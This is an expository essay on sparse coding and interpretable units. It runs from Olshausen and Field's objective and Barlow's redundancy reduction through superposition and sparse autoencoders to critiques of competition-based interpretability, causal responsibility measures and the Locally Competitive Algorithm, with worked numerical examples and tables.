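# Sparse coding as a route to interpretable units: competition, sparsity and decorrelation

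## Sparse coding and what it means to interpret a unit

Sparse coding represents each input, such as a small patch of a photograph, as a sum of a few patterns drawn from a large set that is learned from the data. It began in vision research as a theory of why neurons in the brain respond to the things they do. AI researchers have since applied it to the internal activity of language models, hoping that the resulting units will be easier to understand than the models' own neurons. This hope rests on three properties the units are meant to have: they compete to explain each input, most of them are inactive at any moment, and their activity is largely uncorrelated, even where the patterns they represent overlap.

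A "unit" is one element of a code, such as a neuron in a network or a coefficient in a sparse code. Its activation is a number that measures how strongly the code uses it for a given input. In sparse coding, each unit also has a dictionary element, the fixed pattern it adds to the reconstruction when active.

### The objective

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, model an image patch $I(x,y)$ as a weighted sum of dictionary elements $\phi_i(x,y)$, with the activations $a_i$ as the weights. They look for the elements and activations that minimise

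$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

The first term sums the squared differences between the patch and its reconstruction over the pixel positions $x,y$. The second penalizes activity. $S$ is the penalty on a single activation, $\sigma_i$ is the typical size of unit $i$'s activations, which puts all units on the same scale, and $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction error to accept in return for less activity. Olshausen and Field tried three penalties, $-e^{-x^2}$, $\log(1+x^2)$ and $|x|$, and got similar results with each. Summing $|x|$ over units gives the L1 penalty that most later work uses. A count of the active units, L0, would express the aim more directly, but it changes only in jumps, so it has no useful gradient for gradient descent.

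An L1 penalty on activity favors a few strongly active units over many faint ones. Suppose the squared activations of two units must sum to 1. If one unit carries all the activity, the penalty is 1. If they share it equally, each has an activation of about 0.71 and the penalty rises to 1.41. The penalty can also be read as a belief, held before seeing the image, that each activation is probably near zero and occasionally large, independently of the others.

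Neither the activations nor the dictionary is known at the start, so the algorithm alternates between them. It holds the dictionary fixed and adjusts the activations for each patch until $E$ stops falling. Then it holds the activations fixed and moves each dictionary element a small step towards whatever the reconstruction missed, in proportion to how active its unit was. The algorithm could lower a penalty on raw activations without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every activation and lengthening every element to compensate. To prevent this, Olshausen and Field adapt the length of each element so that all units keep the same variance.

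A dictionary is overcomplete when it has more elements than the input has dimensions. Many different sums of elements then reproduce the same patch, and the penalty determines which one is used. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, point out that because the elements overlap, only those needed to represent the patch are active, so a unit's activation is no longer a linear function of the input. A unit may stay inactive on a patch that closely resembles its element if another unit represents the patch better.

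### Local, dense and sparse codes

*Sparse coding in the primate cortex* (Földiák, 2002) classifies codes by the fraction of units active at once. In a local code, one unit stands for one item, as each key on a keyboard stands for one letter. In a dense code, about half the units are active for any item, as in the binary ASCII code for the same letters. A sparse code lies between the two, with a small but varying group of active units.

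With 100 on-off units, a local code can represent 100 items, a sparse code with exactly five active units about 75 million, and a dense code $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Local codes are very easy to read, but nothing learned about one item carries over to another, because no two items share a unit. Decoding anything from a dense code requires looking at the whole population, and two items presented together are hard to separate. Sparse codes can represent several items at once and let similar items share units.

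Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, distinguish two quantities that are both called sparsity. Population sparseness is high when few units are active for a given input, and lifetime sparseness is high when a given unit is active for few inputs. Imagine a hundred identical units that all fire on one input in fifty. Each has high lifetime sparseness, but population sparseness is low on those inputs because every unit is active. A penalty on activity does not rule this out. This is one reason the reconstruction term is needed, since a hundred copies of one unit can reconstruct very little.

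A code can be sparse in both ways and still have meaningless units. Földiák imagines giving each item a small, randomly chosen set of units. Such a code could be as sparse as one whose units stand for features of the item, and it would still identify items well, but its units would mean nothing and similar items would not get similar codes. Sparsity alone therefore cannot make a unit interpretable. The units must also be tied to structure in the data, which sparse coding does by learning a dictionary.

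### From Barlow to edge-like elements

The physiologist Horace Barlow (1961) supplied the founding idea in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*. He proposed that the relays between sense organ and cortex recode their messages to remove redundancy while losing little information. Under his simplifying assumptions, this meant reducing the number of nerve impulses by encoding common inputs with few impulses and rare inputs with more.

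His smallest example has two input fibres, A and B, and two output fibres. Both inputs fire infrequently, and B almost never fires without A. Silence in both inputs is the most common case, so the code represents it by silence in both outputs. B firing alone is the rarest, so it makes both outputs fire. To preserve all the information, one output fibre must then fire exactly when A and B differ. Nobody could describe that fibre by its response to A alone or to B alone. An efficient code can therefore have units that represent something definite but look odd to an observer who tests one input at a time.

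Barlow also speculated, for amusement as he put it, that very few units, perhaps only one, might represent the whole sensory scene at any instant. In 1972, *Single Units and Sensation* presented a more moderate version as doctrine. It held that the sensory system represents the stimulus as completely as possible with the fewest active neurons, and that each high-level neuron corresponds to a pattern of events about as complex as those a word symbolises. The expectation that a unit can be labelled goes back at least to this comparison with words, though Barlow called his dogmas speculative.

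*What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?* (Field, 1994) supplied the missing connection to the statistics of the inputs by contrasting two ways of exploiting redundancy. A compact code, such as principal components analysis, finds the directions along which the data vary most and keeps as few of them as it can. A sparse distributed code keeps all its units and uses each equally often over the whole class of images, but only a few for any one image. *What Sparseness Means for Brains, AI, and Learning* (Graham) describes a figure of Field's in which the data points lie along two slanted lines. The principal axes miss both lines, so nearly every point needs a moderate amount of each axis, whereas axes laid along the lines describe each point with one large number and one close to zero. Field measured 55 natural scenes and found that filter responses were most sharply peaked around zero, with the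 heaviest tails, when the filters had the bandwidths of cells in the visual cortex.

Field chose his filters in advance, but in the 1996 paper that made the idea famous, *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field learned them from images. They trained 192 dictionary elements, starting from random patterns, on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest. After about 400,000 patches, most of the elements had become localised, oriented and selective for a particular scale, and looked like short edges and bars. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex have much the same preferences. The reconstruction error was 10% of the image variance, and the kurtosis of the activations, a measure of how peaked and heavy-tailed their distribution is, rose from 7 with the random dictionary to 20 with the learned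 one. Principal components of natural image patches don't have this structure, and most of them don't resemble the receptive field of any known cortical cell. The algorithm allows an overcomplete dictionary, with more elements than pixels, but this experiment used only 192 elements for 256 pixels.

In the same paper, Olshausen and Field ran a less well-known test that matters more for deciding whether to trust such units. They built artificial images from known sparse components (single pixels, gratings and overlapping wave-like patches), and the algorithm recovered those components. This is good evidence that the method can find the true components when the data really are sparse sums. For landscapes, the true components are unknown. The edges the algorithm finds are plausible and match cortical cells strikingly well, but neither fact shows that photographs are made of edges in the way that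 the artificial images were made of gratings.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A neuron in an artificial network is easy to interpret if it is monosemantic, meaning it responds to one coherent concept. Some neurons are, but many, particularly in language models, are polysemantic, responding to several concepts with no evident connection. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context.

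The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). It starts from the assumption that a network represents a feature of its input as a direction in the space of neuron activations. If there are more useful features than neurons, the directions cannot all be perpendicular, but the network can still represent more features than it has neurons, with some interference between them.

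*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses an example with three colours in two neurons that makes the mechanism concrete. Red is the direction $(1, 0)$, green is $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and blue is $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The first neuron goes up for red and down for both green and blue, and the second goes up for green and down for blue, so neither neuron represents a single colour. We can read the colours back by projecting the neurons' activity onto each direction. If only red is present, the readings for red, green and blue are 1, −½ and −½, and a rectifier (ReLU), which sets negative numbers to zero, leaves only red. If red and green are present together, their readings are only ½ each. Superposition causes little interference as long as features rarely occur together, which is the same sparsity that the coding objective favours.

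Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They generated artificial features, each zero with a set probability, and trained a small network to compress 20 of them into five dimensions and then recover them, with a rectifier at the output. When the features were always present, the network represented the five most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the network represented more of them, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions. A version without the rectifier never represented more than five. This shows that superposition happens in toy networks, but Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real ones.

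Polysemantic neurons have possible explanations other than superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a network with no more features than neurons could give each feature its own perpendicular direction, yet its neurons would still look polysemantic if those directions were rotated away from the neuron axes. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work in which polysemanticity arises incidentally, from regularisation or noise in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and adds that dictionary learning can recover interpretable features even without superposition. Researchers therefore need not settle the hypothesis before building sparse units, but finding interpretable units does little to confirm it.

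### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer's activity is a sum of a few feature directions out of many, then it has the form that sparse coding assumes for images, and the same objective should apply. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train for this purpose. In the notation of *AudioSAE* (2026), with a rectifier as the nonlinearity, its encoder and decoder are

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

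Here $x$ is the vector of activations in one layer of the network under study, and takes the place of the image patch. The vector $f(x)$ holds the activations of the SAE's own units, usually many more than $x$ has entries. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary elements, $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, and the $b$ terms are constant offsets. Training minimises the average over many inputs of

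$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

which is how *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) writes the standard objective: squared error plus an L1 penalty, as in 1996. The main departure is in the encoder. Olshausen and Field solved for the best activations afresh for every patch, whereas an SAE computes them in one pass, which is fast but loses some quality, a loss known as the amortisation gap. Speed is what makes the method practical at scale. Google's Gemma Scope 2, as *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes it, supplies SAEs and related tools for the whole Gemma 3 family of language models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

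### Three senses of "interpretable"

Researchers who call SAE units interpretable may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Researchers who call a unit interpretable most often mean that a person can say what it responds to. They look at the inputs that activate it most and find a phrase that describes them. Interpretability in this sense depends on both the unit and the reader, and it is easier to obtain than one might think. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports a 2021 finding that the top examples for randomly chosen directions in a network formed coherent patterns about as often as those for its trained neurons. A code can also be more interpretable without performing better in other ways. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, describe a 2012 experiment on word representations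 in which a sparse code scored 92% on a test of human interpretability, against 46% for a dense alternative, while the two did about equally well at predicting human behaviour and brain scans.

A stronger claim is that the unit matches a real cause of the data, a variable that exists whether or not anyone has named it. Olshausen and Field could check this in their artificial data because they had put the gratings there themselves. Klindt and colleagues give conditions under which sparse coding provably recovers the true underlying variables. For real data, where those variables are unknown, they use measures of human interpretability as a proxy. This proxy can fail because a unit may match a real cause and still be hard to interpret, as Barlow's "A and B differ" fibre would be for most observers, or it may be easy to label and match no real cause. It is also less clear what would count as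 a cause for an SAE, because its data are a network's activity. The cause might be something in the world that the text describes, or a quantity that the network computes for internal use.

In the remaining sense, a unit is interpretable if it accounts for some of the network's behaviour, so that suppressing or raising its activation changes the output as one would expect from its description. A layer may carry accurate information about, say, the language of a passage in a direction that no later layer uses. A unit aligned with that direction would have a good label and a real cause behind it, but removing it would not change the output. The question of a unit's effect on behaviour hardly arose for the edge-like elements of 1996, which described photographs and had no network downstream.

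## The claim that few, competing units can be held responsible for an input

Kim, Onweller and colleagues (2020), in *The Interpretable Dictionary in Sparse Coding*, argue that competition is what makes the units of a sparse code interpretable. They define interpretability as the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A model is interpretable only if its components are, so designers have to build interpretability in from the start. (Kim and colleagues follow the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in distrusting explanations added to a finished black box.)
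2. In an ordinary feed-forward network, each unit responds to the input independently of the others. Many units therefore respond to the same part of it, and nobody can tell what any one of them contributes.
3. When units compete, a few of them account for each part of the input and the rest are silent, so anyone can read off what each active unit contributes.
4. Units that compete, are rarely active and overlap little are therefore interpretable components.

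They illustrate this with a parent who finds a broken window in the living room and 10,000 children running around, and asks which of them is responsible. In one version, every child raises a hand, some higher than others, and the parent learns nothing. In the other, hands begin to go up, but a child called Connor tells his siblings to put theirs down because he did it, and only his hand stays up.

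The two versions correspond to two ways of computing activations. A feed-forward layer multiplies the input $x$ by a weight matrix, $a = Wx$, so each activation depends only on the input and that unit's own weights. In sparse coding, the activations must together rebuild the input, $x \approx \Phi a$, where the columns of $\Phi$ are the dictionary elements, so whether a unit should be active depends on what the others already account for. If one element matches the input almost exactly, its unit responds strongly in the feed-forward layer, but so does every unit with a partial match. In the sparse code, that one unit is enough to rebuild the input, so the other activations fall to zero.

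### The experiment on information graphics

Kim and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 information graphics, such as line graphs and bar graphs, which they wanted a computer to describe to people who cannot see them. These images suit the question because their designers included every part for a reason. The researchers resized each image to 128 by 128 pixels and trained a dictionary of 128 elements, each 16 by 16 pixels, that could be placed at every fourth pixel in each direction. Each image therefore has 32 × 32 × 128, or 131,072, activations. They solved for these with an algorithm in which active units inhibit others with similar elements.

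For comparison, Kim and colleagues trained a convolutional autoencoder, a feed-forward network that learns to reproduce its input, with filters of the same number, size and spacing. Trained on clean images, it learned no recognisable patterns. They then added noise to the input, which forces the network to learn some of the images' structure. Strong noise gave structured filters but made training unstable after about 120 passes through the data. Moderate noise gave stable filters that looked like edges and line segments, and they treated this version of the autoencoder as the best.

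| | Sparse coding | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Units active on a sample patch | 5 of 128 | 128 of 128 |
| Mean cross-correlation between activation maps | 29.54 | 420.80 |
| Standard deviation within an image | 118.35 | 259.63 |
| Standard deviation across images | 89.44 | 15.06 |

An activation map is the set of one unit's activations at every position in an image. Across the dataset, about 4% of the sparse units were active on a typical image. Kim and colleagues also picked similar-looking filters from each method, a red diagonal line and a blue diagonal line. The autoencoder's red and blue filters both responded to nearly any fine detail, and their responses were almost identical. The sparse units responded only where the image closely matched their elements.

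These results show that the code is sparse, but some of the numbers exaggerate the contrast with the autoencoder. The autoencoder's activations come from convolving the image with its filters, and a convolution gives exactly zero only by coincidence, so the count of 128 out of 128 mostly reflects the lack of a threshold. It would be more informative to know how many of the autoencoder's strongest activations are needed to rebuild the patch as well as the five sparse units do.

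The cross-correlations have a similar problem. Values in the hundreds can't be correlation coefficients, which lie between −1 and 1, so they must depend on how large and how frequent the activations are. Suppose two sparse units are each active at 4% of positions, independently of each other, with an activation of 1. The average product of their activations is 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.0016. Two dense units that are always active, with activations that vary slightly and independently around 0.2, have about the same average squared activation as the sparse units (0.04), but their average product is about 0.04, which is 25 times higher, even though neither pair is statistically correlated. Kim and colleagues scaled the weights to make the responses comparable in size, but that does not remove this effect, so a fourteenfold difference between mostly-zero maps and maps with no zeros is weak evidence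 that the sparse units carry more distinct information. The standard deviation within an image may be more informative. For sparse coding it is four times the mean, which suggests that most pairs of units hardly overlap and a few overlap a great deal. Kim and colleagues don't discuss those few pairs, which may include redundant units.

A larger gap is that the experiment did not measure interpretability. Nobody rated the units. The researchers chose which filters to compare by eye and labeled them themselves, describing one element as responding to large or multi-line text and another to empty space. Kim and colleagues define interpretability in terms of a person understanding the cause of a decision, but neither network made a decision that could be tested this way. The researchers showed that their code has the properties from which they infer interpretability. That inference still needs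 separate support, because Földiák's code with randomly assigned units is also sparse, yet its units have no meaning.

The result is also less like a single child confessing than it looks. Four per cent of 10,000 children is 400 raised hands, and 4% of the activations for a whole image is over 5,000. Each active unit accounts for a small piece of the image at a particular place, so the number to inspect for any one patch is manageable.

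### The "Halle Berry" unit

An earlier model from the same group comes closer. Its name refers to recordings from the human medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory. *Explicit Object Representation by Sparse Neural Codes* (Waydo, 2008) describes how researchers recorded from epilepsy patients who already had electrodes implanted for medical reasons, and showed them about 100 pictures of people, animals, objects and buildings. Most neurons did not respond strongly to any of the pictures. A few responded to one person across very different photographs, and one of these fired both for pictures of the actress Halle Berry and for her written name. Waydo analysed recordings from 1,425 units and concluded that the code is very sparse, but probably not as extreme as one neuron per person. He also applied sparse coding to image features that change little with viewpoint, and obtained units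 selective for categories such as motorbikes and for individual faces.

In *Deep Sparse Coding for Invariant Multimodal Halle Berry Neurons*, Kim, Hannan and Kenyon (2017) trained several layers of competing sparse units on photographs of faces, each paired with an image of the person's printed name. A joint layer of 512 units combined the two inputs. When the team presented 75 pairs for Halle Berry and 75 random pairs, unit 326 responded strongly to her and little to anyone else. It also responded when shown only her face or only her name, and a simple threshold on its activation picked out her face with nearly 90% accuracy. The unit was more active for Berry dressed as Catwoman than for two other actresses in the same role. Of the 512 joint units, 306 responded to both faces and names, compared with 27 in a feed-forward autoencoder with the same layout.

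This result is striking, but the team made it more likely by adding pictures of Berry until she accounted for 370 of the 5,763 images, second only to George W. Bush with 530. They reasoned that a frequent face is more likely to get its own unit, and Bush got one as well. But the dataset had 2,189 people and the model had only 512 joint units, so most people can't have had their own. Unlike the autoencoder, the sparse model also had feedback from higher layers to lower ones, so it isn't clear that competition produced the units that respond to both faces and names. By the team's measure of sparsity, about 20% of the joint layer was active on average, or roughly 100 units. Someone who watched only unit 326 would usually know whether Berry was in the picture, but would miss whatever the other active units represented.

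The group later extended competition to whole pathways. In *The Selectivity and Competition of the Mind's Eye in Visual Perception* (Kim, Daniali and colleagues, 2020), two pathways, one trained on faces and the other on general objects, compete to reconstruct an image.

### One cause or several

Statisticians already use the word "responsibility" for something close to what the parent wants to know. A mixture model assumes that each data point comes from exactly one of several clusters. The responsibility of cluster $k$ for a point $x$ is the probability that $x$ came from that cluster:

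$$r_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k\,p_k(x)}{\sum_j \pi_j\,p_j(x)}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is how common cluster $k$ is, and $p_k(x)$ is the probability density of the point $x$ under that cluster. The responsibilities sum to 1, so one can rise only if another falls. For example, if two equally common clusters are bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 and 4, their responsibilities for a point at 1 are about 0.98 and 0.02. For a point at 2, both are 0.5.

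In a mixture model, the value of 0.5 for each cluster means that one of them produced the whole point and we cannot tell which. In a sparse code, two activations of 0.5 mean that each element went into the sum at half strength. The parent's question assumes a single culprit, so it fits a mixture model better than it fits the method Kim and colleagues use it to illustrate.

Saund (1995), in *A Multiple Cause Mixture Model for Unsupervised Learning*, drops the assumption of a single cause and lets several causes "share responsibility" for the data. The units still compete, as one of his examples shows. The input is three pixels, 1 1 0, and the model's only unit has the pattern 1 1 1. If the unit's activation is $m$, the model predicts that each pixel is on with probability $m$, so the log-likelihood of the input is $2\log m + \log(1-m)$. This is highest at $m = 2/3$, a compromise between the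 two pixels that match the unit's pattern and the one that doesn't. If a second unit with the pattern 1 1 0 is added, it responds fully and the original unit's activation drops to zero, although the input is the same. A unit's activation therefore depends on which other units are in the dictionary, and someone who has labelled a unit may have to relabel it when the dictionary grows.

How strongly units should compete depends on how the causes combine to produce the data. Dayan and Zemel (1995), in *Competition and Multiple Cause Models*, point out that if causes interact, a model has to represent the interaction. They propose a rule more cooperative than a mixture of experts, in which just one cause generates each output, and more competitive than Saund's "noisy-or" rule, in which each active cause has a separate chance of turning a pixel on. Lücke and Sahani (2008), in *Maximal Causes for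 Non-linear Component Extraction*, place these rules on a scale that runs from adding the causes to using only the strongest. Suppose two active causes each act on a pixel with strength 0.5. Sparse coding adds them and gives 1. The noisy-or gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75. Lücke and Sahani's rule takes the larger value, 0.5, so a single cause determines the pixel. Competition can also be partial. In cooperative vector quantisation, which Ghahramani discusses, units compete within groups, and the groups work together to reproduce the input.

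The choice between taking the maximum and taking the sum matters for pictures because objects hide one another. Where they overlap, we see only the nearer object, and Lücke and Sahani note that the maximum is always closer to this than the sum. Information graphics are full of overlaps, such as a plotted line that crosses a gridline. Each pixel at the crossing belongs to either the line or the gridline, but a code that adds its elements must either leave an error there or use another unit to correct it, and a unit active for that reason would correspond to nothing in the graphic.

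### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, define responsibility in a way that allows for any number of causes. They start from a simple test: a vote caused a candidate's victory if the candidate would have lost without it. When the result is 11–0, no vote passes this test, yet it would be odd to conclude that nobody's vote caused the victory. Chockler and Halpern therefore ask how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on the vote in question. If the smallest such number is $k$, the vote's degree of responsibility is

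$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

If the candidate wins 6–5, switching any one winning vote would change the result, so $k = 0$ and each winning vote has responsibility 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before one more switch could change the result, so each vote has responsibility 1/6. At 1001–0, each vote has responsibility 1/501. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that the measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people assign responsibility.

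These degrees need not add up to 1. They add up to 6 in the 6–5 election and to 11/6 in the 11–0 election, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) stresses that they do not act like probabilities. A voter's responsibility also depends on more than the number of votes they control. In one of that paper's examples, one voter controls 8 votes, another controls 3, and both back the winner. The first voter has responsibility 1, and the second has responsibility 1/2 if the first could have split the 8 votes evenly between the candidates, because the other 3 would then have decided the election. A weakly active unit might likewise matter more than its activation suggests.

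The definition gives Kim and colleagues some support. Suppose the outcome is that the code reconstructs a patch to within some small error. If each of five active units supplies something the others don't, removing any one of them spoils the reconstruction, and each has responsibility 1. If a hundred active units overlap heavily, removing several does little harm, and each has a low degree of responsibility. Chockler and Halpern apply the same reasoning to computer systems, where they want no component to have a high degree of responsibility because a system that depends on no single part tolerates faults. A sparse code with little overlap has less of this redundancy, so its units are easier to hold responsible.

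### Joint throws, twins and false confessions

Suppose several children threw stones at a window. If two stones hit it together and either would have broken it, each throw has responsibility 1/2. If it took both stones to break the window, each throw has responsibility 1. A rule that holds only one child responsible is wrong in both cases. Sparse coding can keep several units active, but its penalty discourages each additional one, which makes sense only if few causes usually act at once.

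Saund argues that a preference for few active units is the wrong assumption for dense images. His example uses 8-by-8 grids in which each of 16 horizontal and vertical lines appears with probability 0.625, so about ten are present at a time. An older version of the task had equally simple and independent causes, but each line appeared with probability 1/8. Saund's model has no preference for few active units and recovers all 16 lines from both sets of images.

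People may have a similar bias towards few causes. *Causal competition based on generic priors* proposes that learners with limited data favour a small number of strong causes and discount weaker ones, even when the causes occur independently. If so, people could find an explanation with few causes satisfying even when many causes contributed.

In a mixture model, two identical and equally common clusters always receive equal responsibilities, so the tie is visible. With two identical dictionary elements, an L1 penalty does not determine how the activation is split between them, since activations of 1 and 0 give the same reconstruction and penalty as 0.5 and 0.5. If the elements differ slightly, the one that better matches the patch can receive all the activation. This looks like a confident attribution, but a small change in the patch could switch the activation to the other element.

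Chockler and Halpern discuss a case with the same structure. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's arrives first. Her throw shattered the bottle, although his would have done so a moment later. Her degree of responsibility depends on which alternatives we allow. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never struck the bottle, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw, and her responsibility is 1. If we rule this out because Billy never misses, we have to suppose that he didn't throw, and that one change reduces her responsibility to 1/2.

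When two units are nearly identical, the active one is in Suzy's position. If a researcher deletes it and holds all other activations fixed, the reconstruction fails, and the unit appears fully responsible. If the researcher instead lets the remaining units compete again after the deletion, the other unit of the pair becomes active and the reconstruction still succeeds. Under this second procedure, the deleted unit's responsibility is only 1/2. Researchers who delete units to learn what they do should therefore report which procedure they used.

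The active units can also misidentify the cause of an input. Sparse coding finds the best account of an input that its dictionary allows. If the dictionary has no element for the true cause, the units with the nearest elements become active instead, and competition suppresses other units whose activity might have cast doubt on that explanation. Even the selective unit 326 would misclassify about one face in ten at its reported accuracy.

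Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as its expected degree of responsibility, given what the agent believes. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows which. The one with the bullet has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, while each has a degree of blame of 1/10. The responsibilities in a mixture model resemble these degrees of blame, since they divide a total of 1 among components, only one of which generated the input. A marksman with a blank who is certain that he had the bullet has a degree of blame of 1 but a responsibility of 0. Similarly, a sparse code can activate the wrong unit. It normally reports only the final activations, which do not show how close the competition was.

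### Accounting for an input and causing it

A sparse-coding algorithm computes activations from an input that already exists, so no unit can have caused that input. The code offers a hypothesis about how the input could have arisen, as a sum of certain patterns in certain amounts. Each active unit represents one of these possible causes.

Whether the hypothesis is true depends on the data. It holds for Olshausen and Field's artificial images, which were sums of known patterns. It may fail for an information graphic, whose causes include the numbers its author wanted to plot. A few units may reconstruct part of a red line perfectly even if nothing in the code corresponds to the rise in prices that the line depicts.

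Kim and colleagues are right that anyone can determine directly and exactly what each unit adds to the reconstruction, but this is true of any code whose reconstruction is a weighted sum, however dense. A list of five contributions is much easier to take in than an equally exact list of 128, especially if large positive and negative contributions cancel in the longer list. But both lists describe the reconstruction, whereas Kim and colleagues define interpretability by the cause of a decision. A claim that a unit is responsible therefore has to name the outcome, because a sparse autoencoder's unit that represents something later layers do not use could have responsibility 1 for the reconstruction and 0 for the language model's answer.

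## Making the units compete

An ordinary feed-forward layer computes each activation separately, so competition needs an additional mechanism. The best-known one in sparse coding is the Locally Competitive Algorithm (LCA), which Rozell, Olshausen and colleagues (2008) introduced in *Sparse coding via thresholding and local competition in neural circuits*. Kim and colleagues used it to encode their information graphics. More recently, Kasenbacher, Ruepp and Ecke (2026) ran it on an Intel chip designed to imitate networks of neurons, in *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2*.

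### The Locally Competitive Algorithm

The LCA keeps two numbers for each unit. One is the activation $a_k$. The other is an internal state $u_k$, comparable to a neuron's membrane potential, which builds up before the unit becomes active. Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, write the rule as

$$\tau\,\frac{du_k}{dt} = b_k - \sum_{n\neq k} G_{kn}\,a_n - u_k, \qquad a_k = \max(u_k - \lambda,\ 0)$$

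The drive, $b_k = \phi_k^\top x$, measures how well the unit's dictionary element matches the input. It stays constant while the algorithm runs. Without the other terms, it would be the response of a feed-forward layer with the dictionary elements as its weights.

The final term, $-u_k$, is a leak that pulls the state back towards zero, so a unit without competitors settles at $b_k$ instead of growing without limit. The time constant $\tau$ sets how fast the state changes.

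The sum in the middle is lateral inhibition. Each active unit $n$ lowers the state of unit $k$ in proportion to the activation of $n$ and to the overlap $G_{kn} = \phi_k^\top \phi_n$ between their elements. If all elements have length 1, the overlap is 1 for identical elements and 0 for perpendicular ones, so an active unit strongly inhibits its near-duplicates and does not inhibit unrelated units. Silent units inhibit nothing, however high their states, so inhibition usually runs in one direction.

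A unit is active only when its state exceeds the threshold $\lambda$. Its activation is then the state minus $\lambda$, and otherwise it is zero.

These terms together produce explaining away, as a little algebra shows:

$$b_k - \sum_{n\neq k} G_{kn}\,a_n = \phi_k^\top\Big(x - \sum_{n\neq k} a_n\phi_n\Big)$$

The bracket contains the input minus the contributions of all the other units. A unit's state therefore tracks how well its element matches this remainder, and it falls as other units account for the same part of the input. Once the states stop changing, the activations minimise half the squared reconstruction error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the activations. This is the sparse-coding objective with an L1 penalty, and the threshold $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty.

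### A worked example

Suppose a two-dimensional dictionary has three elements, A = (1, 0), B = (0.8, 0.6) and C = (0, 1), and the input is (0.8, 0.6), identical to B. The overlap is 0.8 between A and B, 0.6 between B and C, and zero between A and C. The feed-forward responses of A, B and C are 0.8, 1.0 and 0.6. All three units appear to be involved, and the elements weighted by these responses add up to (1.6, 1.2), twice the input.

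When the LCA runs from rest with a threshold of 0.1, all three units cross the threshold almost immediately. After three time constants, their activations are about 0.30, 0.52 and 0.20, which already gives a fair reconstruction. Competition then slowly raises B's activation and lowers the other two. C reaches zero after about 20 time constants and A about two later, and the activations settle at 0, 0.9 and 0.

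At that point B lowers A's state by 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, from 0.8 to 0.08, and C's state from 0.6 to 0.06. Both are now below the threshold. A's element matches the input as well as it did at the start, but B now accounts for nine-tenths of that match.

Kim and colleagues describe the winner as the unit that charges up fastest and then suppresses the others. In this example, all three units become active, so charging up fastest matters little and the penalty determines the outcome. With a threshold of zero, the same inhibition would leave the activations at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, which reproduce the input exactly. Inhibition alone prevents double-counting of evidence, but it can still divide the input among all the units. The threshold also causes an error known as shrinkage. B's activation is 0.9 when it should be 1.0, so the reconstruction is 10% too small.

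Suppose instead that the true causes were A at a strength of 0.8 and C at 0.6. They add up to (0.8, 0.6), which is the same input, so the LCA again settles on B alone. B can reconstruct the input exactly with an L1 norm of 1.0, while the true pair needs 1.4. The LCA reaches the same result even when it starts near the true causes. If A and C begin at 0.7 and 0.5, where they would settle without B, the part of the input they leave unexplained still gives B a net drive of 0.14. B crosses the threshold and gradually displaces them.

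No rule that uses only this input can be right in both cases, so the mistake isn't a flaw specific to the LCA. The L1 penalty assumes that one strong cause is more likely than two, which is a poor assumption if A and C usually occur together. The problem is less severe in higher dimensions with less overlap. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) cites a result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If at most $K$ of $N$ possible causes are active, an input with on the order of $K\log(N/K)$ dimensions is enough to identify them, provided that the dictionary meets certain conditions. Two dimensions are too few to distinguish every pair of causes from every other pair.

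### Other forms of competition

| Method | A | B | C | Reconstruction of (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 | (1.6, 1.2) |
| Inhibition without a threshold | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| LCA, threshold 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | (0.72, 0.54) |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Top 2, tied weights | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 | (1.6, 0.6) |
| One-winner clustering | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | (0.8, 0.6) |

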